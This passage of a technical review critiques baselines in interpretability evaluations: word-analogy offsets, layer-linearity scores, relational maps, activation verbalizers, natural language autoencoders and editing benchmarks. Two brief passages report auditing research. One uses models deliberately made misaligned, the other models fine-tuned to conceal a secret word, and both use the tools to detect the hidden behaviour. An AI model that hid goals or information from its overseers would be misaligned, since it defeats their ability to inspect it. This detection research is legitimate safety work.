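The term b · b* measures the similarity between the two words of the second pair, such as "king" and "queen", which would be similar in any sensible space. The term oₐ · o_b measures whether the offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to measure. The last term doesn't involve b*, so it doesn't affect which candidate is chosen. On the Google News vectors, the similarity term was the largest. The offset term was almost always smaller, though it was positive for every relation.

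The same algebra explains why b usually wins without the exclusion rule. For vectors of length 1, b* beats b only if

oₐ · o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The right-hand side is half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition holds when the cosine between them is above 0.5 (an angle below 60 degrees). The average measured cosine was only 0.295 for inflections such as plurals and past tenses, and lower for other relations.

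Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so adding one to b moves a long way from it, but in a direction where no other word is closer. The threshold of 0.5 is also the same for short and long offsets. The cause is therefore not that the offsets are too short to leave the neighbourhood of b, as Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) suggested in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*. Flat diagrams of parallelograms don't show this, and Schluter (2018), in *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat*, objects to using two- or three-dimensional projections as evidence for analogies.

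### How parallel is parallel enough?

A cosine of 0.295 is far below 1 but may still be far above chance, depending on how chance is defined. If country names lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, every arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to Beijing. This would be true even if the space did not encode which capital belongs to which country.

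Fournier and colleagues therefore compared real pairs with shuffled ones, which keep the same words but match them wrongly. This is a construction-matched null. They propose two measures:

- The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of one relation.
- The pairing consistency score (PCS) is the probability that two correctly matched offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones. It is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

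They applied both to the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations of 50 word pairs each. The results for the Google News vectors were:

| Type of relation | Example | OCS | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | student, students | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | bake, baker | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | Athens, Greece | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
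| Lexicographic | sofa, couch | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Offsets between completely random words had an OCS of 0.000. Encyclopedic relations look more regular than derivational ones when compared with that baseline, but less regular when compared with shuffled pairs. This is because most of the agreement among encyclopedic offsets comes from the regions that the two sets of words occupy, and would remain if countries were paired with the wrong capitals.

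The new measure, PCS, also ranks sets of word vectors differently. On inflections, word2vec scored 0.686 on the usual analogy test and Numberbatch, which draws on an external knowledge base, scored 0.360, but Numberbatch had the higher PCS, at 0.924 to word2vec's 0.851. PCS depends only on how often real offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones, so a small but reliable difference would produce a high score even if the offsets were too weak to find the answer.

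### Wrong conclusions from the exclusion rule

The exclusion rule can also remove the correct answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer is already in the question. This may be why, in Fournier and colleagues' data, word2vec scored slightly higher on encyclopedic relations without the rule (0.203) than with it (0.198). On inflections, removing the rule lowered the score from 0.686 to 0.099.

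The consequences were more serious in research on social bias. In a well-known finding, word vectors complete "he is to doctor as she is to what?" with "nurse". Nissim and colleagues point out that the program could not have answered "doctor", because the rule excludes words that appear in the question. When they lifted the rule, the offset method did answer "doctor". This doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased, since without the rule the method returns b for almost any question. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases but argue that analogies are a poor way to find them. They describe a study whose first version ran its queries backwards by mistake. Its researchers still found the stereotypes they expected, by choosing among the top few answers.

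The problem also appeared with vectors for whole sentences. *Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) built questions from pairs such as "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan", and reported scores with and without the rule. Without it, averaged GloVe word vectors fell from 0.82 to 0.41 and BERT-Base from 0.65 to 0.15, while GenSen, one of the 19 methods, rose from twelfth place to third.

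### What the offsets still carry

Offsets carry relational information, but how much depends on the relation. The PCS for inflections is 0.851, well above chance, while the values for synonyms and similar relations are barely above it. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) call the regularity weak, with offsets closer to perpendicular than to parallel, and find that it plays only a small role in success on the standard test. They warn that a theory of why the test works may therefore explain something of little interest.

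One regular-looking relation shows how uneven the offsets are. Rogers and colleagues took ten verb pairs such as "tell" and "retell" and added each offset to "marry". Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". The others led to words such as "fiancée", "eloped" and "marrying". A method that learns from many examples what the target words have in common, and then looks for such a word near b, did much better on BATS and lost nothing when the question words were allowed. The vectors held more information than one offset could extract. (A relation may also be better described by a linear map plus a constant than by a fixed offset.)

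The pattern does not seem to come from memorized word pairs. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that it persists after researchers remove every word pair in a relation from the training text. The paper derives the pattern from a model in which words have yes-or-no attributes that determine which words occur together.

Vector arithmetic can solve some analogies in a modern language model even when the question words are allowed as answers. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China in Llama-2-7b this way. Accuracy was 47% on the raw activations and rose to 80% after they transformed the activations with the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. Nearness to the added word cannot explain this result, because the word nearest to China, for example, is China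 itself, which counts as an error. However, the search covered only the words in the task, which makes the correct answer easier to find than in a full vocabulary. The method did worse on some grammatical tasks, where the wrong answer was often one of the question words.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, compared offsets with nearness on answers that people and six language models gave to open-ended analogies. Ranking the vocabulary by similarity to b alone placed these answers higher on average than the offset method did, but a few bad misses heavily affect that average, and the offset method did better near the top of the list. When people rated the answers, their preference for the models' answers over the human ones was stronger where the models' answers had offsets more parallel to the first pair's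 (a standardized coefficient of 0.205) and slightly weaker where those answers were more similar to b (−0.097). These offsets came from GloVe vectors. Offsets in the language models' own activations predicted the ratings much less well, with coefficients of 0.033 to 0.094 for single words, compared with 0.193 for GloVe.

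## Maps and descriptions of activations compared with copying the input

Since the work on word analogies, researchers have fitted maps more complex than a constant offset from one set of language model activations to another, and have trained models to describe activations in words. In both cases the input can already contain most of a good answer. One layer's activations closely resemble the next layer's, and a description of an activation can score well by describing the text that produced it.

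### Why almost any layer looks linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a linear map can predict the activations after a layer from those before it. Put the activations of many tokens before the layer into a matrix X, one row per token, and the activations after it into Y. Subtract the mean from each, then divide each matrix by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get X̃ and Ỹ. The linearity score is

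linearity score = 1 − min over A of ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

where A can be any matrix. This is the share of the variance in Y that the best linear map explains. It came out close to 1 in every model they tested, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models, and the headline figure is 0.99.

Copying the input is enough to get most of this, for the same reason that it gets a high cosine. Here Y = X + F, where F is the layer's output with its mean subtracted. One map that the formula allows is to leave X as it is, and the error is then F. The score therefore cannot be lower than

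1 − ‖F‖² / ‖Y‖²

If the layer's update F is orthogonal to the residual stream X and r times as large, this floor is 1/(1 + r²), the square of the cosine similarity for copying the input. When F is a tenth the size of X, the score is at least 0.990, even if F is random noise.

The same algebra shows what the score does measure. The best linear map for Y makes exactly the same error as the best linear map for F, because X itself is a linear function of X. Let q be the share of the variance in F that a linear map from X explains. Then

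linearity score = 1 − (1 − q) ‖F‖² / ‖Y‖²

With r = 0.1, a layer scores 0.990 if its output has no linear component, 0.995 if its output is half linear, and 1 if its output is perfectly linear. If the copying score is the floor, the floor-corrected score is exactly q, the linearity of what the layer adds.

Razzhigaev and colleagues emphasize this point themselves. They report that each layer's contribution to the stream is small, and that linearity drops significantly once they subtract the earlier activations from the later ones. They also warn that nearly linear layers can combine into a nonlinear whole. For example, suppose each of 32 layers adds a vector that is perpendicular to the stream and a tenth as long. Every layer has a linearity score of at least 0.99, but copying the first layer's input explains only 1/1.01³², or 73%, of the variance at the end.

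The residual-free score also shows increases that the raw score cannot, because a score that starts at 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01. Fine-tuning raised the residual-free score in all seven models and on all four tasks that Razzhigaev and colleagues tried, by as much as 0.38 for OPT-1.3B on a set of yes-or-no questions.

Subtracting the residual only helps if the difference is then rescaled. Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, apply the score to models that read both text and images, and report high linearity with and without the residual part. Their printed formula for the residual-free score is

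1 − min over A of ‖X̃A − (Ỹ − X̃)‖²

The best A here is the previous best A minus the identity matrix, which gives the same error and score. If their code follows this formula, the second result only repeats the first. They also fitted the map to 1,563 text tokens with 4,096 dimensions each. With fewer tokens than dimensions, a linear map can almost always fit any target perfectly, including random numbers. For their 21,964 image tokens, it would still explain about 19% of the variance in pure noise. Testing the map on tokens left out of the fitting would remove this second problem.

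### Feed-forward blocks on their own

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measures the linearity of feed-forward blocks, the parts of transformer layers that process each position separately after attention has moved information between positions. Whipp fitted the best affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from each block's input to its output and computed R² on held-out tokens. The output used as the target does not contain a copy of the residual stream.

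The results vary widely rather than being uniformly 0.99. For one early and one late block, the table also gives the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, when that block is replaced with its affine map.

| Model (12 blocks) | Lowest and highest R² | Second block: R², rise in perplexity | Eleventh block: R², rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22, 0.996 | 0.95, +1.1 | 0.67, +5.5 |
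| Pythia-160m | 0.45, 0.99 | 0.45, +63 | 0.86, +12 |
| llama-160m | 0.37, 0.98 | 0.47, +19 | 0.56, +8.8 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have blocks of the same size and the same activation function, so neither feature determines how linear a block is. Whipp concludes that linearity is a learned property of each block. In all three models, replacing the more linear of the two blocks degraded the model less, but no single R² threshold identifies safe replacements across models.

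Whipp also found an error in the opposite direction. After 3,000 steps of ordinary training, a linear map reached an R² of only about 0.25 on GPT-2's second block, while the exact solution reaches 0.95. A researcher who used the undertrained map as a baseline would have concluded that the block was strongly nonlinear.

This doesn't undermine the pruning results in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, which rest on the model's behaviour. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the layers with the highest linearity scores one after another, and found that a model could lose a few without much loss of performance. But removing a layer is the same as copying its input to its output, so the experiment shows that the model can do without what those layers add. That would be true of any sufficiently unimportant layer, linear or not.

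A second comparison gives better evidence for linearity. Replacing the layers with linear maps trained to imitate them raised perplexity less than removing the layers did, although some of that advantage may come from the extra training. The raw score is still a reasonable guide to pruning, because it is high for layers that add little and for layers that add something linear, and both kinds are good candidates for removal.

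### Relations as affine maps

A study of factual relations did test copying, and its method won. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked at how a model completes sentences such as "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation for "Miles Davis" at an intermediate layer, and o the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The claim is that, for many relations, one affine map takes s to o for every subject. They call the map a linear relational embedding (LRE):

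LRE(s) = βWs + b

W is the average of the model's Jacobian over eight example subjects. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that gives the change in o for a small change in s. The constant b comes from the same examples, and β is a number above 1 that corrects for slopes that are too shallow.

The main measure is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map leads to the same next token as the full model. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mostly in the model GPT-J, and kept only the facts that the model got right. They compared the LRE with four alternatives:

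- The identity baseline decodes s directly into a token.
- The translation baseline adds a constant vector to s, as the offset method does for analogies.
- Linear regression fits a map to the same number of examples.
- The early LRE starts from the subject's initial embedding, before any layer has processed it.

The LRE was the most faithful method for all four types of relation (factual, commonsense, linguistic and social bias), and it exceeded 60% faithfulness on almost half of the relations. But no method exceeded 6% on company CEOs, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly.

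They also used the map in reverse, to compute the edit to the "Miles Davis" activation that should make the model answer "guitar". They compared this with two trivial methods that write the answer straight into the subject's position. In the relations they examined in detail, the LRE edit did about as well as inserting the activation of a real guitarist, and its results differed from those of both trivial methods.

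Copying is a weak baseline for this task because the input is a musician's name and the correct answer is an instrument. A stronger trivial baseline is to give the same answer to every question. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) explains how an LRE can end up doing this. The map adds a correction for the new subject to the average output for the example subjects. If β is too small, the average dominates and the map returns much the same answer for every subject.

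### The gain in cosine, and the most frequent answer

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, build the identity baseline into their measure. They fit an affine map from subject vectors to object vectors by regression, use it to predict the object vector ô for each held-out subject, and define linearity as the gain in cosine over leaving the subject vector unchanged:

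Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

They take s from a middle layer and o from a late one, and average each over the tokens of the name or the answer. They report a linearity of 0.94 for the relation between a landmark and its country. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged subject vector must have had an average cosine of at most 0.06 with the answer, and subtracting the identity baseline changes very little here. The average object vector for the relation would be a harder baseline, because anisotropy alone can give it a high cosine.

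The size of the gain can mislead for the same reason. Lu and colleagues report a linearity of 0.62 for company chief executives, although the best map in the earlier study almost never led to the right name. The two studies used different models and fitted the map differently, but a map could also greatly increase cosine similarity by reaching the region where people's names lie, without finding the right person.

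Lu and colleagues therefore also measured faithfulness and compared it with the score from always giving the model's most frequent answer for the relation. The last column below uses this majority-answer score as the floor.

| Model | Faithfulness of the map | Majority answer | Margin | Floor-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.527 | 0.198 | 0.329 | 0.41 |
| Llama | 0.564 | 0.199 | 0.365 | 0.46 |
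| Mistral | 0.542 | 0.198 | 0.344 | 0.43 |
| Qwen | 0.548 | 0.199 | 0.349 | 0.44 |

The maps close more than 40% of the gap between always giving the majority answer and agreeing perfectly with the model. Across 28 relations, Δcos correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90, so it ranks relations well even though its absolute size is hard to interpret.

Δcos was meant to predict hallucination. When Lu and colleagues asked four models about invented people, companies and stars, the models made up answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. A map that only adds a constant vector to s gave correlations of 0.57 to 0.81, so this finding hardly depends on the fitted matrix. The number of possible answers could partly explain the link. After controlling for the effective number of different answers, the link was still positive but no longer statistically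 significant (p = 0.09), though it persisted under the five other controls of this kind.

### How specific the maps are to their relations

A map can beat every baseline described so far without representing the relation it is named after. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations. Several maps scored above 0.7 on a relation they were not fitted to. For instance, the maps for the typical gender of an occupation and of a university degree overlapped. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X", rather than individual relations.

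They also trained one compact model to produce the maps for 79 relations. On new subjects it averaged 0.42, against 0.30 for the majority guess, a floor-corrected score of only 0.17. (They scored against the true answer, not the language model's own, so this is not directly comparable with the table above.)

Rohweder and colleagues tried to predict how faithful a relation's LRE would be without using the relation. They computed Jacobians for entities of one type, such as countries, under the neutral prompt "{} is known for". They applied the average map to each subject to rank every token in the vocabulary, and checked how high the model's answer to the relation's question ranked. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, LRE faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for people's fathers to 87.5% for capital cities. The relation-blind score had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with faithfulness, and 0.784 after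 they controlled for the number of subjects per answer and the frequency of the answer tokens.

On their reading, a relation gets a faithful linear map largely when the subject's activation already evokes the answer, whatever the question. The evidence is correlational, and they chose each LRE's layer and β on the same subjects they scored. One of the simpler predictors in their comparison amounts to copying, because it decodes the subject's activation unchanged. Its correlation with faithfulness was only 0.21 in OLMo but 0.79 in Qwen3 8B, where it beat both versions of their own method (0.66 and 0.62). The benefit of the Jacobian over plain copying therefore depends heavily on the model.

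Rohweder and colleagues tested what each part of an LRE contributes. They split each map into its constant and its subject term, then combined the constant from one relation with the subject term from another.

| Relation | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
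| Position in sport (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport played (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The numbers measure correct answers. The constant alone does poorly, so these maps do more than return a default. But in three of the four cases, using the subject term from a different relation works nearly as well as using the original one. This suggests that the constant selects the type of answer and the subject term supplies information that several relations share.

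Scoring only the first token of an answer can also allow a constant baseline to score well. For the question of which university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always returned "University" would agree with the model 59% of the time.

### Descriptions that restate the prompt

Activation-to-text methods pass an activation from a target model to a second language model, the verbalizer, which describes the activation or answers questions about it. If the target has just read a sentence about France, the verbalizer may correctly report that the text is about France, but anyone who has the sentence already knows that. A trivial input-only baseline gives the verbalizer the text instead of the activation.

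Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this baseline. Information is privileged in their sense if one can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into an untrained verbalizer, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer and gives it the activations of all tokens at a layer. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. These are the average accuracies:

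| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it produced one output per layer of the verbalizer and was marked correct if the answer appeared in any of them. LIT significantly beat the text-only baseline on both athlete questions with Llama, by 0.07 and 0.08, but not on average.

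Because a matching score does not prove that the verbalizer works from the text, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary language model answering from the reconstructions had an average accuracy of 0.64, the same as LIT's. The activations therefore preserve the text well enough for a verbalizer to recover it and answer from its own general knowledge.

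Li and colleagues next tested facts that only the target had learned, by fine-tuning it on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. Patchscopes and LIT both scored 0.00 on all six attributes. The verbalizer may have been unable to produce unfamiliar answers, so they taught it such facts too. When both models had learned them, Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and LIT 0.24. When only the verbalizer had, the averages were 0.37 and 0.27, although the target's activations could not have contained the answers. Whether the target had learned the facts made no visible difference. Lucky guesses may account for part of the scores, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

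### Autoencoders that write English

The main activation-to-text method of 2026 replaces question answering with reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer to turn an activation into a short text and a reconstructor to turn the text back into the activation, and they score the reconstruction by explained variance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the method as replacing a sparse autoencoder's code with an English description.

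A description could score high by repeating the prompt word for word, even though it would contain nothing new. Because the reconstructor begins as a copy of the target model's early layers, it could use the repeated prompt to recompute something close to the original activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, list this as a degenerate solution of the training objective.

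The training procedure gives a rough idea of how high a score restating the text can earn. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries of the preceding text that Claude wrote, which typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. With 0.35 as the floor, a final score of 0.7 corrects to 0.54. However, 0.35 is the score for one kind of short summary, and some of the later gain could come from restating the text in more detail.

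Descriptions can be false and still allow good reconstruction of the activations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeats the training on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with starting summaries that Claude deliberately wrote to be false. This autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for the normal one, although a second model judged 99.3% of its statements implausible. One reason may be that even the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder whose starting summaries covered only the end of the text still reached 0.67. In the normal autoencoder, plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions often contain false details, and advise reading them for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

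The evidence for these descriptions therefore has to come from other tests. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation halfway through a rhyming couplet, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", and adjusted related words. They then steered the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions, and it changed its rhyme about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of the model had wrongly taken a user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. They also gave the tool to automated agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents found the root cause more often than agents with baseline tools.

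Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, either from the text alone or from descriptions of four to eight activations from that text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. However, the text also contained the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The verbalizer, which wrote the descriptions, has also had training that the plain Qwen3-8B has not. A stricter baseline would be a verbalizer with the same training that received the text instead of activations.

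Results are weaker for questions about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In their own test, the descriptions had to reveal whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and better versions of the method did not raise them. On two other tests, scores fell late in training even as reconstruction kept improving.

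Researchers can also design the task so that restating the prompt does not help. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They described how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models. The secret word is not in the prompt, and if both models read the same prompt, the subtraction removes much of what the prompt contributes.

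*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps the list of candidate concepts fixed, replaces the activation with one from another source, and checks whether the ranking of the candidates changes. If a method ignored the activation, the ranking would stay the same. A change does not show that the information is privileged, however, because the ranking would also change for a method that recovers the prompt from the activation.

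## Editing scores that give credit for not editing

Researchers also edit activations or weights to change what a model does. A benchmark for these edits has to measure whether the intended change happened and whether other behavior stayed the same. If an edit is meant to make a model believe that Paris is in Japan, the model should name Japan as the country but still answer that people in Paris speak French. A method that does nothing fails the first test completely and gets a perfect score on the second, so its overall score depends on how the benchmark combines the two.

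### Four ways to combine two scores

Let T be the share of cases in which the target changes as intended, and P the share in which everything else stays the same. A benchmark can take their arithmetic mean, their harmonic mean 2TP/(T + P), their product, or the gain over no edit. An unedited model has T = 0 and P = 1, so the gain is

(T − 0) + (P − 1) = T + P − 1

The table compares a precise edit with three trivial ones. The destructive edit always produces the new answer but ruins everything else.

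| Edit | T | P | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Product | Gain over no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precise edit | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Destructive edit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destructive edit in a random half of cases | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean of T and P is 0.5 for all three trivial edits. The harmonic mean and the product are zero when T or P is zero, but a coin flip between doing nothing and destroying everything still has a harmonic mean of 0.5. Computing the harmonic mean for each case before averaging fixes this, because every case then scores zero. Without that change, only the gain, T + P − 1, is zero for all three edits. The gain is also the floor-corrected arithmetic mean, obtained by subtracting 0.5 from (T + P)/2 and dividing by 0.5.

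### RAVEL and the edit that does nothing

The *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a city. The researchers run Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the part the method picked out with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. "Cause" is the share of cases in which the answer changes to the one for Tokyo, here Asia. "Isolation" is the share in which answers about the other attributes, such as language, are still correct for Paris. The final score is the arithmetic mean of the two.

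An edit that does nothing should have a cause score of 0 and an isolation score equal to the model's ordinary accuracy. That accuracy averaged 95.4% across the benchmark's five entity types, ranging from 94.3% to 97.1%, so doing nothing should get a combined score of about 0.477, the mean of 0 and 0.954. Huang and colleagues do not report this baseline.

The published code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *RAVEL* (2024), supports the estimate. In its example, the prompt asks which country Tokyo is in, and the replacement comes from a sentence about Vancouver. The correct answer is "Canada" if the edit should change the country and "Japan" if it should leave the country alone. An unedited model outputs "Japan", so it fails the first test and passes the second.

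The floor would be higher if many pairs of entities had the same value, because an unedited model would give the "new" answer by accident. The published results suggest that few pairs do. Physical objects in the benchmark have only four possible sizes, so at least a quarter of randomly chosen pairs would match. Yet one method that left the other attributes intact 98% of the time had a cause score of only 2% for size.

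Some of the published edits change almost nothing. A method that learns which neurons to replace changed the birth years of Nobel laureates in 0.0% of cases on new prompts and left the other attributes intact in 96.9%, for an average score of 0.48. The tuning procedure encourages this because Huang and colleagues choose each method's settings by the highest average score. When a method cannot make a precise edit, the highest-scoring setting may be one that changes almost nothing.

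The next table shows the main results corrected using 0.477 as the floor. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of directions by training directly on such replacements, and the multi-task versions are also trained to leave other attributes unchanged.

| Method | Score, new entities | Corrected | Score, new prompts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 0.405 | −0.14 | 0.395 | −0.16 |
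| Principal components | 0.395 | −0.16 | 0.391 | −0.16 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.486 | 0.02 | 0.468 | −0.02 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 0.488 | 0.02 | 0.509 | 0.06 |
| Neuron mask | 0.522 | 0.09 | 0.498 | 0.04 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 0.537 | 0.11 | 0.539 | 0.12 |
| DAS | 0.565 | 0.17 | 0.573 | 0.18 |
| Multi-task DAS | 0.601 | 0.24 | 0.656 | 0.34 |

Huang and colleagues included a trivial baseline, replacing the whole activation, but doing nothing would have scored higher. Their best method still clearly beats doing nothing, though its score falls from 0.656 to one third after correction. The correction may be a little harsh, because some attributes, such as a city's country and language, are hard to separate in the model, so a perfect score may be impossible.

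The SAE's average score is about the same as the score for doing nothing, but the SAE does edit some attributes. On new cities, it changed the country 70% of the time, with an isolation score of 40%. For language, it changed the answer 5% of the time, with an isolation score of 92%. The two attributes have similar averages, 0.55 and 0.48, although the first comes from a crude edit that often works and the second from an edit that hardly does anything.

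The choice of mean can also reverse a ranking. Averaged over all city attributes, the SAE scored 0.819 on isolation and 0.237 on cause, while the adversarial probe scored 0.516 and 0.462. The SAE scores higher than the probe on the arithmetic mean (0.528 to 0.489) but lower on the harmonic mean (0.37 to 0.49).

The score for making no edit also depends on how the attributes are weighted. A city has six attributes, and Huang and colleagues give the target attribute as much weight as the other five together. If they had weighted all six equally, a perfectly accurate model with no edit would have scored 5/6, or 0.83.

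Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, reuse RAVEL with the same average. They keep the entities and prompts on which the model is most accurate, which should put the do-nothing score close to 0.5. A supervised method that they trained as an upper reference reached 0.87, so the useful range is only about 0.37 wide. An SAE that scores 0.72 has covered roughly 60% of it. (SAEs with random, frozen decoders still score 0.57 to 0.62, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.)

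The exact baseline differs between SAEs because the test gives the model the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activation. That reconstruction can change the model's answers even if the edit changes none of the SAE's features. The right baseline for each SAE is therefore its own reconstruction with no features replaced, which could score well below 0.5 if the reconstruction is poor.

### Harmonic means in knowledge editing

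Work on editing facts in a model's weights has used the harmonic mean since at least 2022. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME and a test set of false facts to insert. They measure three things:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds the new, false answer more probable than the true one.
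- The paraphrase score applies the same test to rewordings of the prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the inserted one.

The paper's combined score is the harmonic mean of the three. The paper also reports this score for the unedited model, and it is well above zero. The last column below adds the arithmetic mean for comparison.

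| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 76.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 90.6 |

The unedited model already prefers the false answer in 22.2% of cases, so none of the components of its score is zero. With 30.5 as the floor, the corrected scores are 0.84 for ROME, 0.50 for fine-tuning, and 0.07 for Knowledge Neurons, an earlier editing method. Fine-tuning inserts every fact but damages similar ones, and the harmonic mean penalizes this as intended. Fine-tuning's arithmetic mean is much higher, at 76.1.

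Specificity scores should also be compared with the unedited model's score. The unedited model scores 78.1 because it already gets many of the similar facts wrong. ROME scores 75.4, so its edits cause a net loss of 2.7 points rather than spoiling a quarter of these facts. The unedited model's score is the ceiling for a preservation score and the floor for a change score.

### AxBench and a missing row

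In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) score steering by the harmonic mean of three ratings. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. They then steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave every response three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expresses the concept, whether it is related to the instruction, and whether it is fluent.

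Stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 strengths for each concept and method, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and measured its score on five others. This makes the comparison fairer, since no method loses only because its strength was badly chosen.

The table gives the average steering score next to the average AUROC for detecting the concept in a text, a separate task in the same benchmark.

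| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with few added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

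Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Prompting's lead comes from the 9B model, where it scored 1.07 at both layers. On the 2B model, prompting and LoReFT were nearly level, at about 0.71. The difference of means, the method also used for Jeong's emotion vectors, beat the SAE on both tasks. The linear probe detects concepts about as well as any method but hardly steers at all, so a direction that separates texts does not necessarily change what the model writes.

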